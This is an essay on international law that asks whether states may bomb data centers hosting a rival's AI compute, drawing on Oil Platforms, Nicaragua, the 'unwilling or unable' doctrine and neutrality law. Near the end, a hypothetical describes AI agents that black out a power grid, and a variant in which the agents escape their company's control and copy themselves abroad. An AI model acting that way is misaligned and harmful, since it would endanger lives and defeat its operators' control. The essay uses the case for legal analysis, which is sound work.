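Some supporters of the war put less weight on imminence. JINSA, a Washington institute that favors close military ties with Israel, argued that the campaign continued a long-running armed conflict with Iran. Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, objected that Iran had not attacked the United States since the twelve-day war of June 2025 and that the two governments had been negotiating. An attacker in the peacetime case might point to years of cyberattacks and proxy clashes with the rival, but the same objection would apply if those had died down.

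When a war is already under way, a state that started it unlawfully cannot use Article 51 to justify bombing its rival's compute, however heavily the rival's army depends on it. As Milanovic writes, "there is no right to self-defence against force being used in self-defence". The self-defense claim could succeed only if the rival struck first.

### Necessary and proportionate

The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) arose from American attacks on Iranian oil installations during the Iran–Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later the US Navy attacked two platforms. The following April a mine damaged the American warship Samuel B. Roberts. The Navy responded by wrecking two more oil complexes as part of a larger operation against Iran's navy.

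The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American plea of self-defense. It called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which left the United States no discretion over what its security required. The United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the oil platforms it attacked. To the Court, this suggested that the United States had not seen hitting them as necessary. One platform had been a "target of opportunity" that the Navy had not identified in advance. The Court also found the 1988 operation out of proportion to a single mine strike that killed nobody and did not sink the ship.

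Delay can also defeat a claim of necessity. In *Nicaragua*, the Court noted that the United States had begun its measures in December 1981, months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive.

A court that followed *Oil Platforms* would probably count it against an attacker if nobody had asked the operator to close the rival's account before the strike. If one of ten data halls on a campus served the rival's army, the attacker would struggle to justify destroying the other nine.

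### How far the host is involved

Whether a state defending itself may use force on the host's territory depends mostly on what the host has done. In May 2026 Redaelli and Bultrini analyzed this question for the Gulf states with American bases, covering a range of conduct from closing the bases to joining the operation. They treat the American and Israeli campaign as aggression, and their scheme makes sense only if the state using the bases is the aggressor. The scheme applies fairly well to compute, except that a government always knows when it hosts a foreign air base but may not know what a data center's customers are running.

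A host that closes its foreign bases gives Iran no ground for using force against it, and may defend itself if Iran attacks anyway. Redaelli and Bultrini doubt that any Gulf state would do this, because it would have to shut installations protected by defense treaties and intern American troops. A country that hosts compute has an easier option, because it can bar the rival's armed forces from its data centers and still let banks and online shops use them. It is then only renting facilities to foreign companies, which is not an attack on anyone.

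The next host lets the bases support the war, for example by moving troops, weapons and fuel, but no attack starts there. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the rule on knowingly helping with another state's wrongful act, covers this host if the act would also be wrongful had the host committed it. The injured state may take countermeasures but may not use force, and Redaelli and Bultrini stress that even a complicit host keeps its own right of self-defense. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which works on reparations for war victims, a helping state owes compensation only for the damage its own conduct caused, which is not necessarily all of it.

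For compute, this host is a knowing supplier, such as a state whose ministry ran the rival's military logistics on government servers after the rival had invaded a neighboring country. In most host countries, a private company sells the compute, and its act is not the state's just because the state owns shares in it. The attacker would have to show that the government itself helped, perhaps by telling the company to take the contract. If the rival is fighting in lawful self-defense, there is no wrongful act to assist and Article 16 does not apply.

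Governments have given this kind of help without being bombed for it. In 2003 Italy opened its airspace and bases to the coalition that invaded Iraq, and thousands of American troops deployed from Germany. Chatham House (2016) noted that the invasion raised questions about whether states that let the invading forces through were breaking international law. Redaelli and Bultrini describe such states as non-belligerents, a disputed status between neutrality and war.

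Under Article 3(f) of the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, a host state commits aggression if it allows territory that it has placed at another state's disposal to be used "for perpetrating an act of aggression against a third State". Redaelli and Bultrini read the article as requiring more than the existence of a base. The United Nations' *Definition of Aggression* notes that the 1974 definition was meant to guide the Security Council, which has rarely if ever used it that way.

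Not every act of aggression is an armed attack, and on a strict reading of Nicaragua, merely lending territory is not one. Redaelli and Bultrini avoid this problem by treating force on the host's territory as defense against the state that launches the attacks. If a base provides "indispensable launch, command, and support functions", so that disabling it would materially impede the attacks, they think the victim may strike it, but only as far as needed to end its contribution. The ICJ has never ruled on this argument. If the argument is right, the host could not lawfully respond with force to a strike that stayed within those limits.

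The host is not necessarily a party to the war. Russia invaded Ukraine partly from Belarus in 2022, and an expert mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe concluded that serving as a staging ground did not by itself make Belarus a party.

Finally, if a host's officers approve targets or its own forces take part in the strikes, the host is itself attacking, and the victim may defend itself against it directly. Article 17 of the Articles on State Responsibility also makes a state responsible for a wrongful act that it directs and controls. The International Committee of the Red Cross treats a state as a party to a conflict when its support is part of the collective conduct of hostilities, as with intelligence that the supported side uses immediately in attacks. In a data center, the host would meet this standard if its officers ran the targeting system alongside the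 rival's, feeding it their own radar data or approving the list of targets it produced, but not if it only rented out the chips.

### Can a data center resemble a launch site?

Most arguments about military compute will depend on whether a site merely supports the rival's war or is a place from which the rival attacks. Redaelli and Bultrini's test covers command as well as launch, and software that picks targets and assigns drones to them does part of a headquarters' work. A data center that runs this software during the strikes is therefore closer to a launch site than a fuel depot is, even though no missiles take off from it. A site that trained the targeting model a year ago, or that stores old drone footage, is more like the depot, because destroying it would not stop an attack under way.

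A data center will often fail the test, because no single site is indispensable if the rival can move the software to another region within minutes. A system that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips is harder to move. The attacker would need to know how much spare capacity the rival has elsewhere, which is hard to find out and harder to prove.

Cyberattacks raise a different problem, because the operation itself may not be an armed attack. Judged by scale and effects, malware that opens a dam and drowns a town probably is one, but stealing files is not. The hackers may also work from the rival's capital and send commands through rented servers in ten countries that have not knowingly allowed anything. An AI system that finds targets and breaks into them while running on the host's chips fits Article 3(f) more closely, since much of the attack is carried out there. But the article applies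 to a state that allows its territory to be used, so if the host doesn't know what is running, the state planning the strike would have to tell it, and then perhaps argue that the host was unwilling or unable to act.

The nearest existing parallel may be Pine Gap, a spy base in the Australian desert that Australia and the United States officially operate together. The base produces information and does not launch attacks. Anthony's *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* suggests that if the base helped direct strikes on Iran, Australia's complicity could technically make it a target for Iranian self-defense, but she does not show that Iran would have met the conditions. Pine Gap also differs from a server hall that the rival's army rents from a company, because the host government helps run it.

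### The dispute over American bases in the Gulf

Iran responded to the American and Israeli attack of February 2026 by firing at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. It told the Security Council that it would regard all of the hostile forces' bases, facilities and assets in the region as legitimate military objectives. Lawyers who agreed that Iran was the victim of aggression disagreed about whether this was lawful.

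Just Security's *Aggression by the United States and Israel, Misdirected Self-Defense by Iran* argues that Iran's right of self-defense against the United States could not justify strikes on bases in the Gulf states. Those states had not attacked Iran, and they insisted that no attack had come from the bases on their territory. The bases that Iran hit also appeared to have had no role in the attacks. Iran might claim that the strikes increased the war's burden on Washington or kept the units there from joining later, but the article considers such benefits too remote and speculative to override the rights of uninvolved states.

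It also cites Iran's own earlier argument against Iran. In 1993, while suing over the oil platforms, Iran told the ICJ that a victim could strike the invading force, but that attacking the aggressor's bases elsewhere would be "directed at the wrong target". The quotation is awkward for Tehran but doesn't quite fit, because Iran was talking about bases in a quite different part of the world, and the American bases in 2026 were just across the Gulf.

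In Middle East Eye's *Is the UK's intervention in Iran war legal?*, Milanovic gives much the same reasons and adds that Iran could have concentrated its fire on Israel or the United States. Ben Saul, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the outlet that Iran could strike American bases in the Gulf even if they had taken no part in the aggression. He also accepted that Iran may not violate neutral territory by attacking an uninvolved base, but said this changes if the base moves troops or shares intelligence and the host does nothing. These statements are hard to reconcile unless one assumes the Gulf states were not neutral.

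Anthony, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, replied to Milanovic in August 2026. She argues that he oversimplifies by describing a strike on a foreign base as a strike on the host. The United States has about 750 bases in some 80 countries, and its agreements with the hosts often give it wide jurisdiction over the bases and give its personnel immunity from local courts. So, depending on the agreement, an attack on such a base is partly an attack on the United States.

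The argument is strongest where the base belongs to the foreign state, as with the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) treats the apparent Iranian drone attack there as an attack on sovereign British territory. Most American bases in the Gulf remain the host's territory, and Anthony herself writes of an attack on both states "to varying degrees", so the host still has a complaint. Her argument also does not settle whether Iran needed to hit a particular base. She thinks the nearby bases were likely to be aiding the war, and cites the lawyer André de Hoogh for the view that logistical support counts as part of an armed attack under Nicaragua. The court in that case held the opposite about support for rebels. She argues more convincingly that a base supplying its own country's bombers belongs to the same armed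 forces as the bombers, which was not true of Nicaragua and the Salvadoran rebels.

The facts may also have changed during the war. *Neighborhood Converted to Complicity in Violation of Jus Cogens*, from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reprints the ministry's protests to the host states. In one, Iran alleges that on 13 March American forces in the UAE fired about 100 rockets at Abu Musa, an island that Iran holds and the UAE claims. Other protests list American jets crossing Emirati airspace to bomb Iran, and surveillance aircraft supporting them. If the rocket allegation is true, Iran had a good argument under Article 3(f) for hitting those launchers. The flights are weaker evidence against any particular base, since the jets could have taken off elsewhere. None of this justifies Iran's strikes on the UAE two weeks before the alleged rocket attack. The collection is only a selection,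 but its earliest protest to the UAE dates from 14 March.

The lawyers also disagreed about who may help the host. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that the United States could defend Qatar against Iran if Qatar asked. Adil Haque of Rutgers University and Janina Dill of Oxford said that it could not, because the United States could stop Iran's attacks on the Gulf by ending its own attack on Iran. On their view, if the rival began the war, it could not cite a strike on its compute in the host as a new reason to bomb the attacker. The host could still call on allies that had stayed out of the war.

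### A commercial site has no status-of-forces agreement

Anthony writes about military bases, and her argument depends on the rights that a host grants by treaty. A company that runs a data center normally has none of these rights. It holds a lease or owns land under local law, the police can enter with a warrant, and its engineers are subject to local courts. The rival's government may have no staff or property in the building.

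Oil Platforms supports this distinction. The United States blamed Iran for mining the Texaco Caribbean, an American-owned ship that did not fly the American flag. The International Court of Justice held that an attack on the ship was not in itself an attack on the United States. By the same reasoning, a strike on an American company's server hall in Bahrain is not in itself an attack on the United States, and a dispute with the United States does not entitle an attacker to hit American companies wherever they are.

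The argument could still apply to part of a commercial campus. Suppose the rival's armed forces lease a closed building there under an agreement between the two governments, post their own guards and keep the host's officials out. An attack on that building would be an attack on the rival's military as well as on the host. More commonly, a military customer uses shared machines that a company owns, and the comparison with a base fails. Iran hit American bases and Amazon's data centers in the same war, and Anthony's argument supports Iran's case only for the strikes on the bases.

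### What the attacker would have to prove

The American lawyers in *Oil Platforms* made claims that an attacker might well make about a data center. They said the platforms gathered intelligence on passing ships, relayed messages for Iran's navy and served as bases for attacks by helicopters and small boats. They produced documents that American forces had seized on one of the complexes. Iran admitted to having a few soldiers and some military equipment there, and said these were for defending the platforms against Iraq.

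The Court was not sufficiently convinced. It treated the platforms as commercial installations despite the soldiers on them, and noted that the United States had offered no such evidence about the two complexes it attacked in 1988. It added that the attacks would have been unnecessary even if the American account was correct.

The Court was just as demanding about proof of who had attacked the ships. It found the satellite images of the alleged launch site unclear and refused to rely on a Kuwaiti officer's description of the missile's path, given ten years later. It called mines with serial numbers matching Iranian stocks "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Because the United States had the burden of proof, the Court did not have to decide who else might have been responsible.

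Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticized the ruling for not explaining what standard of proof the Court applied, and William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, published a rebuttal in 2004. The United States paid no compensation because the Court found that the attacks had not interfered with trade between the two countries, the only thing the treaty in the case protected.

An attacker would find this standard harder to meet for a data center than for an oil platform, because satellites cannot show what the chips are computing. The evidence would have to come from contracts, intercepted traffic or an insider, and identify the particular building. Iran's protests to the UAE give the time and type of aircraft for each alleged raid. An equally specific protest about compute would name the customer, the software and the hall, and might reveal how the attacker knew. A government protecting its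 source would be tempted to strike without disclosing much, and would then have little evidence to present to the Security Council.

### The three cases

In the peacetime case, the rival has trained a model but attacked nobody, so the striking state has no right of self-defense to extend to the host's territory. To claim one, it would need proof that the rival planned an armed attack that the model was about to make possible. Even under the broadest theory of imminence, it would also have to show that striking this site was its last real chance to prevent that attack. Unless the striking state can show both, the host's role hardly matters.

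In the civilian wartime case, the state striking the data center may well be the victim of an armed attack by the rival and so have a right to use force against it. That right does not extend to the data center. Its servers support banks and shops and play no part in the rival's attack, so destroying them would not help repel it, and the host only houses them. Harm to the rival's economy does not justify the strike, since striking any foreign company that trades with the rival would also cause such harm.

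Whether the attacker may strike a site doing wartime military work is arguable. If the rival began the war, the host knowingly lets it run live targeting from the site, and the rival could not quickly move the work elsewhere, Redaelli and Bultrini's test would probably allow a strike confined to the halls that do this work. A lawyer who reads Nicaragua strictly would still say no, because the host has attacked nobody. If the site only handles supplies or stores intelligence, the attacker may demand that the host stop allowing this and may suspend treaty obligations to the host, but may not bomb the site. If the host does not know what its tenant is running, the attacker's first step is to tell it.

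## The argument that the host is unwilling or unable to act

A host government may do nothing even after it learns what its tenant is running. Some governments, above all the United States, hold that a state that has suffered an armed attack may strike the source on the host's soil without permission if the host is unwilling or unable to stop the threat. Under this view, a host that is willing and able is expected to act, and the victim must not strike. Any force must also be necessary and proportionate.

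Governments have mostly used this argument against armed groups that attack one country from camps in another. Israel used it to justify strikes on the Palestine Liberation Organization and Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Turkey used it to justify raids on Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Russia bombed Chechen rebels in Georgia on the same grounds in 2002. Under the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, lending territory or arms to such a group is not in itself an armed attack, so the victim may have no right to treat the host as its attacker. The argument is meant to let the victim strike the group on the host's territory anyway.

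A rival's AI lab is not an armed group, and the rival's army belongs to a state. The law of neutrality has an older self-help rule for wars between states, and the modern test is said to descend from it. In peacetime, the doctrine would most naturally apply to a private company, a criminal gang or an AI system that attacked other countries from a data center. A government that wanted to stop a rival's training run might still invoke it, because "unwilling or unable" is easier to defend in public than an argument that the threat is imminent.

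### Deeks's procedure

Governments used the phrase "unwilling or unable" for years without explaining what it required of them. The most detailed attempt to spell this out is *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012), which draws a procedure from two centuries of state practice. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, assumed that states accept the test, though her critics dispute this. She asked what a government acting in good faith would do before using it.

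The victim should first seek the host's consent, or at least its cooperation. If the host consents, the victim doesn't need the doctrine. Iraq, for example, agreed in 1984 to let Turkey pursue Kurdish guerrillas across the border. A host that refuses to let foreign forces in may still be willing to work with them, or to act alone.

The next step is to ask the host to deal with the threat itself, by arresting the attackers, expelling them or using force. Before British sailors boarded the German ship Altmark in Norwegian waters in 1940, Britain invited Norway to bring the ship into Bergen and search it for British prisoners. Deeks allows an exception where the request would be futile or harmful, such as when the host would warn the group. American officials gave that reason for not telling Pakistan about the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Deeks wants the exception kept narrow and points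 out that even hostile governments have received requests. In September 2001, for example, the United States asked the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders.

The host must then have a reasonable time to respond, which depends on how soon the next attack is likely. If the group has already launched another attack, the reasonable time may be zero.

The victim must also assess whether the host controls the area and has the forces to act there. When the United States attacked North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia in 1970, it argued that Cambodian police had been driven out of the border districts, and Cambodia's former ruler, Prince Sihanouk, admitted that he could not remove the North Vietnamese. Russia had a weaker case for bombing Georgia in 2002, because the United States was training Georgian troops to restore order, and Georgia insisted that it was doing so. The United States criticized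 the bombing.

If the host proposes a plan, the victim must assess it fairly. In Deeks's example, a thousand rebels based in Bulgaria attack Macedonia. Bulgaria offers to send police, but Macedonia thinks only soldiers would be enough. Deeks would ask whether a reasonable state would expect the plan to prevent further attacks. The host does not have to promise to catch every rebel. If the victim is in doubt, it should let the host try, and reconsider if the plan fails.

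Finally, the victim should consider its past dealings with the host. A government that ignored earlier requests, or whose soldiers watched while a group fired across the border, has given some evidence of what it will do. If nobody has attacked from the host's territory before, the victim should be slower to call the host unwilling or unable.

Deeks tested the procedure on Colombia's raid into Ecuador on 1 March 2008. Colombian aircraft bombed a camp of the FARC, a rebel army, less than two kilometers inside Ecuador, killing its second-in-command and about 20 other people. Colombia had not asked Ecuador to act against the camp, and its president called Ecuador's president only nine hours after the raid. Colombia's president had evidence of some 40 FARC incursions from Ecuador in five years, by his own count, but Ecuador could answer that it had destroyed 47 FARC camps in 2007. Four days after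 the raid, the Organization of American States condemned it as a violation of international law. Colombia's president promised not to repeat it.

The victim still judges all these matters itself. Deeks suggests the victim might need clear and convincing evidence, but leaves the standard open. She also accepts that the host could respond with force if it considers the strike unlawful, so a mistaken judgment can start a second conflict.

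### Which states accept it

Elena Chachko and Deeks surveyed governments' positions on the doctrine in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* (Lawfare, 2016). *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) draws on that survey and reports that at least ten states openly endorse the doctrine. They include the United States, Israel, Turkey, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Russia, although Russia backed away from the doctrine when the United States bombed Syria. Another four states, France, Belgium, Iran and South Africa, follow the doctrine in practice without officially endorsing it.

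The bombing of Syria is the main test of how many states accept this argument. On 23 September 2014 the United States wrote to the Security Council that it could strike the Islamic State there because the Syrian government "cannot and will not" confront the group effectively. Corten (2016), in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test*, reviewed the letters and debates that followed. Of the 15 states he lists as bombing Syria, only the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey explicitly relied on the test at the UN, while Germany relied on it implicitly. Britain and France invoked self-defense without mentioning the test. The Arab members of the coalition gave the UN no legal argument.

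The Arab position is especially relevant because Gulf states now host American compute. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, warned in Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015) against counting the UAE, Bahrain and Qatar as supporters of the argument merely because they had bombed the Islamic State. In December 2015, when Turkey cited threats from parts of Iraq that Baghdad did not control, the Arab League condemned the presence of Turkish troops in Iraq and demanded that they leave. The Gulf states that host compute belong to the League and would be unlikely to accept the argument if the target were on their own soil.

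In February 2021 Mexico convened an informal Security Council meeting on the subject, known as an Arria-formula meeting. Governments disagreed as widely as scholars do. Brazil argued that an armed attack must come from a state or be attributable to one, and China argued that using force against a group abroad requires the host state's consent. The United States, Britain, Australia and Turkey defended a wider right of self-defense. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) recounts that a day later American aircraft struck buildings in Syria that Iraqi militias were using.

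Governments still use this reasoning, though not always by name. India bombed sites in Pakistan in May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Its foreign secretary complained that Pakistan had taken no demonstrable step against militant groups in that time. Pakistan had denied any role and offered to join a neutral investigation. That September, Israel struck Hamas leaders in Doha, where Qatar was openly hosting them as a mediator.

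A strike in November 2026 shows that the doctrine may help little when the target belongs to a state. Ukrainian naval drones attacked two Russian vessels in or off the Libyan port of Benghazi, and President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed responsibility, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Even the “Good Guys” Do Not Always Get Everything Right* (2026). Libya's internationally recognized government has not controlled Benghazi for years, so "unable" fits Libya much better than it would fit any country that hosts frontier compute. Schmitt and McLaughlin (2026), in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port*, nevertheless conclude that sinking the warship most likely violated the law of neutrality.

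### The case against the doctrine, and the replies

Critics deny that the test has become customary law. In Opinio Juris' *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, Heller pointed to a footnote in which Deeks wrote that she had found no cases in which states clearly asserted that they followed the test out of legal obligation, and none in which states rejected it.

Heller also thought her history was selective, because it left out raids that other governments condemned, such as Israel's on the PLO's headquarters in Tunis in 1985, Iran's on Kurdish fighters in Iraq in the 1980s, and Rwanda's on Hutu rebels in Congo in the 1990s. And he objected that the law of neutrality could not support the test, because it governs wars between states and predates the UN Charter.

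Supporters reply that the doctrine does not need its own basis in customary law. They argue that Article 51 already allows self-defense when force is necessary, and that force on the host's soil is unnecessary if the host will stop the attack itself. On this view, the "unwilling or unable" test is a way to judge necessity, and state practice only helps to show how governments apply that condition. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, treated the test as law in a 2010 report. Heller answered that Alston had not shown that states agreed, though he acknowledged in *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015) that the United States and Britain had formally endorsed the test by then.

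The reply from necessity works only if Article 51 covers attacks by groups that no state controls, and the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to accept this. Its advisory opinion of July 2004, usually called the Wall opinion, concerned the barrier that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, which Israel defended as protection against suicide bombers. The Court described Article 51 as recognizing a right of self-defense when one state attacks another, and noted that Israel had not blamed the attacks on a foreign state.

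The Court's second reason was that the attacks came from territory Israel controlled, so some lawyers think the opinion leaves open what a state may do about a group based abroad. Three judges doubted or rejected the Court's narrow reading, and Rosalyn Higgins pointed out that nothing in the text of Article 51 requires the attacker to be a state. A year later, in Congo v. Uganda, the Court declined to decide whether states may defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

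Corten worries instead about the word "unable". States already have a duty not to tolerate armed groups that attack their neighbors, which he understands as a duty to make reasonable efforts. Syria was fighting the Islamic State and asking for help, yet the United States treated its failure to win as grounds for bombing its territory without its permission. This requires states to succeed against such groups, not just to make reasonable efforts. The ICJ rejected a similar argument in Congo v. Uganda, where it refused to treat Congo's failure to act against rebels in its remote east as toleration of them.

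Corten is also suspicious of governments that changed their minds. In October 2014 Canada's foreign minister told parliament that there was no legal basis for strikes in Syria. By March 2015 Canada had adopted the American argument, although Syria had still not consented. Corten concludes that politics drove the change. He may be right, but a government can also revise its opinion after its lawyers have studied the question, and what it formally tells the Security Council counts as its position whatever the motive.

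Scholars have not settled the matter since. Three of them debated it in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* and reached three different answers, according to its editors, Marxsen and Peters. One of the three, Dire Tladi, considers self-defense on the soil of an "innocent" state unlawful. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, think the doctrine's mostly Western supporters have not won consistent and widespread support for it. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, surveys the field and still presents the doctrine as one approach alongside others that look for a link between the attack and the host state.

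Perhaps a dozen states assert the doctrine, and many others resist it. A government that relied on it could not be sure of winning in court, but it would have some support from other states, especially if it had been attacked repeatedly and had asked the host for help.

### Paying the host

The usual "unwilling or unable" formula treats a host that refuses to act and a host that cannot act alike, although their moral positions are very different. Ohlin (2022), in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, argues that the two halves have different justifications. Blum and Goldberg draw a practical consequence from the difference. They think a state that enters another's territory to stop an armed group relies on necessity, like a person who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Under Anglo-American private law, that person may enter but must pay for the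 damage.

In the best-known American case, from 1910, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock through a storm, and the shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock. By analogy, Blum and Goldberg would require a state that strikes in an "unable" host's territory to compensate the host for the harm, except harm to legitimate targets. They add that fairness might also call for payment for the violation of sovereignty itself. An "unwilling" host would have a weaker claim, because its refusal to act created the need for the strike.

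For a data center, the exception might cover much of the damage. Blum and Goldberg were writing about armed groups, which usually own their camps and weapons. An attacker that destroyed a hall of rented chips would owe compensation for the substation and neighboring halls, but it could claim to owe nothing for the chips because they were a legitimate target. At a site like Stargate UAE, where the chips probably belong to an Emirati company, the host's economy would bear the largest loss.

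The theory also conflicts with the International Law Commission's view that the plea of necessity does not cover conduct that the rules on the use of force already govern. Still, a government's claim to have no quarrel with the host would be more believable if the government promised compensation in advance.

### Why compute rarely fits

Deeks's procedure begins after an armed attack. Training an AI model or running a data center that serves chatbots to banks is not an armed attack, so the state planning the strike has no threat of the required kind to ask the host to suppress.

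"Unable" is also a poor description of most hosts. Cambodia could not retake its border districts in 1970, but the UAE, Malaysia and Norway have police who can drive to the data center and officials who can have its power cut. Deeks sees the test partly as a presumption that the host can usually stop a threat more easily than the victim can, because it knows the terrain and has officers there. This is even more true of a licensed building with a street address than of a jungle camp.

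A host might be unable to act if it does not control the region where the site stands, or if the rival's armed guards hold the building. A court might also suspend a European government's shutdown order. But a state cannot generally excuse a breach of international law by citing its own domestic law, so a host that owed a duty to stop an attack would still owe it after the court ruled.

A host that leaves a site running is more likely to be unwilling than unable. But "unwilling" implies that the host is refusing to do something it should do. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Such acts include destructive cyberattacks but not training a large model, because no general rule of international law forbids it.

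The dispute over Moonshot's training in Thailand illustrates the difference. American export rules restrict who may use Nvidia's chips, but international law does not oblige Thailand to enforce them. If Thailand had refused an American demand to expel Moonshot, that would not have made it "unwilling" in the sense this argument requires. Otherwise any powerful state could create grounds for a strike by making a demand it expected the host to refuse.

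### A request to a host, with dates

In the peacetime case, suppose the attacker learns on 1 March that the rival's lab has started a ten-week training run in the host. The run will end on 10 May.

On 3 March the attacker asks the host for permission to send its engineers into the site to disable the cooling. The host replies on 7 March that it will not let foreign agents sabotage a licensed business but is willing to receive a delegation. The attacker has sought consent and cooperation, as Deeks requires. The refusal may count against the host later, but she would still want the attacker to ask whether the host will act on its own.

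On 8 March the attacker sends the host a note asking it to stop the run. The host replies on 12 March, asking which armed attack the attacker has suffered and what connects this data center to it. The attacker sends satellite images of the cooling plant and an estimate of the site's power use, but withholds the messages it has intercepted. The material it sends proves that somebody is training a very large model, which the host never denied.

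The procedure stops here, on 12 March, because there has been no armed attack. The host therefore has nothing to suppress, and its first question fully answers the request.

Suppose the attacker still argues that the finished model would amount to an imminent attack, and gives the host until 12 April to act. The deadline is reasonable because the training run will continue for four weeks after it. The attacker's analysts find the host's control and capacity sufficient, because the police can reach the gate within an hour and the national grid supplies the site.

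On 5 April the host proposes to put inspectors in the data halls and forbid the lab to move the model's weights abroad until the host's own experts have tested the model. The attacker wants a complete shutdown, with some reason, since someone could carry the weights out of the building on a few disks. But no attack is under way, so the attacker loses little for now by trying the plan. In Deeks's view, the attacker should accept the plan if in doubt and reconsider if the inspectors are locked out.

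The host's record also counts in its favor. A year earlier, its customs service seized a shipment of smuggled chips at the attacker's request, and nobody has ever launched an attack from its territory.

By the 12 April deadline, the host has answered every note, can close the site whenever it chooses, and has offered a plan that has not yet failed, so it is neither unwilling nor unable to act. If the attacker bombs the site on 13 April, it commits an armed attack on the host, which may use force in self-defence. The attacker can still offer the host better evidence or a share in the inspections, take the matter to the Security Council, or refuse to sell the host chips.

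### The strongest case for the doctrine

Suppose a private company rents a data hall in the host and runs AI agents there that hack another country's power grid. On 10 January they black out a region for two days in midwinter, and dozens of people die. Engineers trace the commands to the hall. The injured government sends the host the technical evidence on 12 January and again on 16 January, and asks it to cut off the company. The host does not reply. On 20 January the agents cause a second blackout.

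Most of the difficulties with the training run do not arise here. Attacks have happened, their effects are comparable to those of a bombing, and more are likely. The host knows about them and has a legal duty not to allow them. It could stop them within an hour, and its silence after two warnings is good evidence that it is unwilling to.

Deeks (2013), in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, applies her procedure to a similar case in which Hezbollah uses servers in Turkey to corrupt an Israeli command system and two Israeli jets crash. She assumes that a cyberattack with effects like those of a military strike is an armed attack, and that a group without a state behind it can commit one. In her view, a country does not breach its duties as a neutral merely because its public network carries the attack's data, but it may if it lets attackers use its servers.

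The procedure works differently with servers than with guerrilla camps. It is much harder to be sure who is behind the attack. The host may want to know how the victim traced the attack, and the victim may not want to reveal its methods. But everyone will know almost at once whether the host's measures have worked, which makes it easier to let the host try first. If the host offers to switch off the server, Deeks thinks the victim should probably accept, even though it would rather keep the server running and spy on the attackers.

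Deeks's exception for hosts that would warn the attackers is more dangerous in this setting, because hackers can move to another country's machines far faster than fighters can move a camp. A government will always be tempted to claim that it had no time to ask. Deeks suggests that states could agree in advance on what each may do in the other's networks after an attack. If the host and the victim had signed such an agreement, the January notes might have been unnecessary.

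If the host stays silent, the victim must still use the least force that will work. It could block the traffic at its own border or ask the company that owns the building to disconnect the tenant. The next option would be to disable the server remotely, though this can do damage elsewhere. In 2008, the US military took down a Saudi website and disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. A missile would be lawful, if at all, only when these measures had failed or would clearly fail, and only against the hall that the agents were using. If the agents had already copied themselves to machines in other countries, destroying the hall would not stop the attacks, so it could not be justified as necessary.

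The legal argument becomes harder if nobody is directing the agents. Suppose the company built them for another purpose, lost control of them and is trying to shut them down. Lawyers would disagree about whether this was an armed attack, since no person or group intended it. It would look more like a disaster spreading across a border. In 1967 Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil it was spilling, and no government protested. But the wreck lay outside any state's territory, so bombing it was much easier to justify than bombing a building in Johor would be. If the host was doing its best to stop a runaway system, Blum and Goldberg's version of the doctrine would fit better, and the victim would owe the host compensation.

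Tladi, Brazil and others who read Article 51 as covering only attacks by states would reject a strike even on the company that meant to cause the blackouts. They would want the victim to go to the Security Council or take countermeasures against the host. That position is hard to maintain while people are dying in the cold, and a government that struck after documenting its warnings would probably face few serious protests.

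But other states could then use the same argument against the United States. Deeks notes that the country is widely seen as a major source of cyberattacks and of the networks of hijacked computers that carry them out. She thinks this gives it a strong interest in a rule that requires other states to ask before they act against servers on American soil.

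## The law of neutrality once a war is under way

The law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war and states that stay out, includes an older argument similar to "unwilling or unable." Governments wrote most of this law in the telegraph era.

The law of neutrality applies only during an armed conflict between states. A country is neutral if it is not a party to the conflict, and it doesn't need to declare its neutrality, according to *Neutrality*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on nuclear weapons and the law. In the peacetime case, the host must rely on the UN Charter instead. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021), a study of how the old rules might apply to computer networks, explains that permanently neutral countries such as Switzerland and Austria have some peacetime duties, but these mostly concern staying out of military alliances.

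### Hague Convention V, article by article

The main text is the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes. Under Article 20, it binds only its parties, and only if every belligerent has joined. That condition is hard to meet because the UAE, Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia have not joined (Kudrin, 2026, *The U.S.-Iran War*). Lawyers therefore use the convention mainly as evidence of customary law.

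Article 1 makes the territory of neutral powers "inviolable", so belligerents may not fight there. Article 2 forbids them to move troops, munitions or supplies across it.

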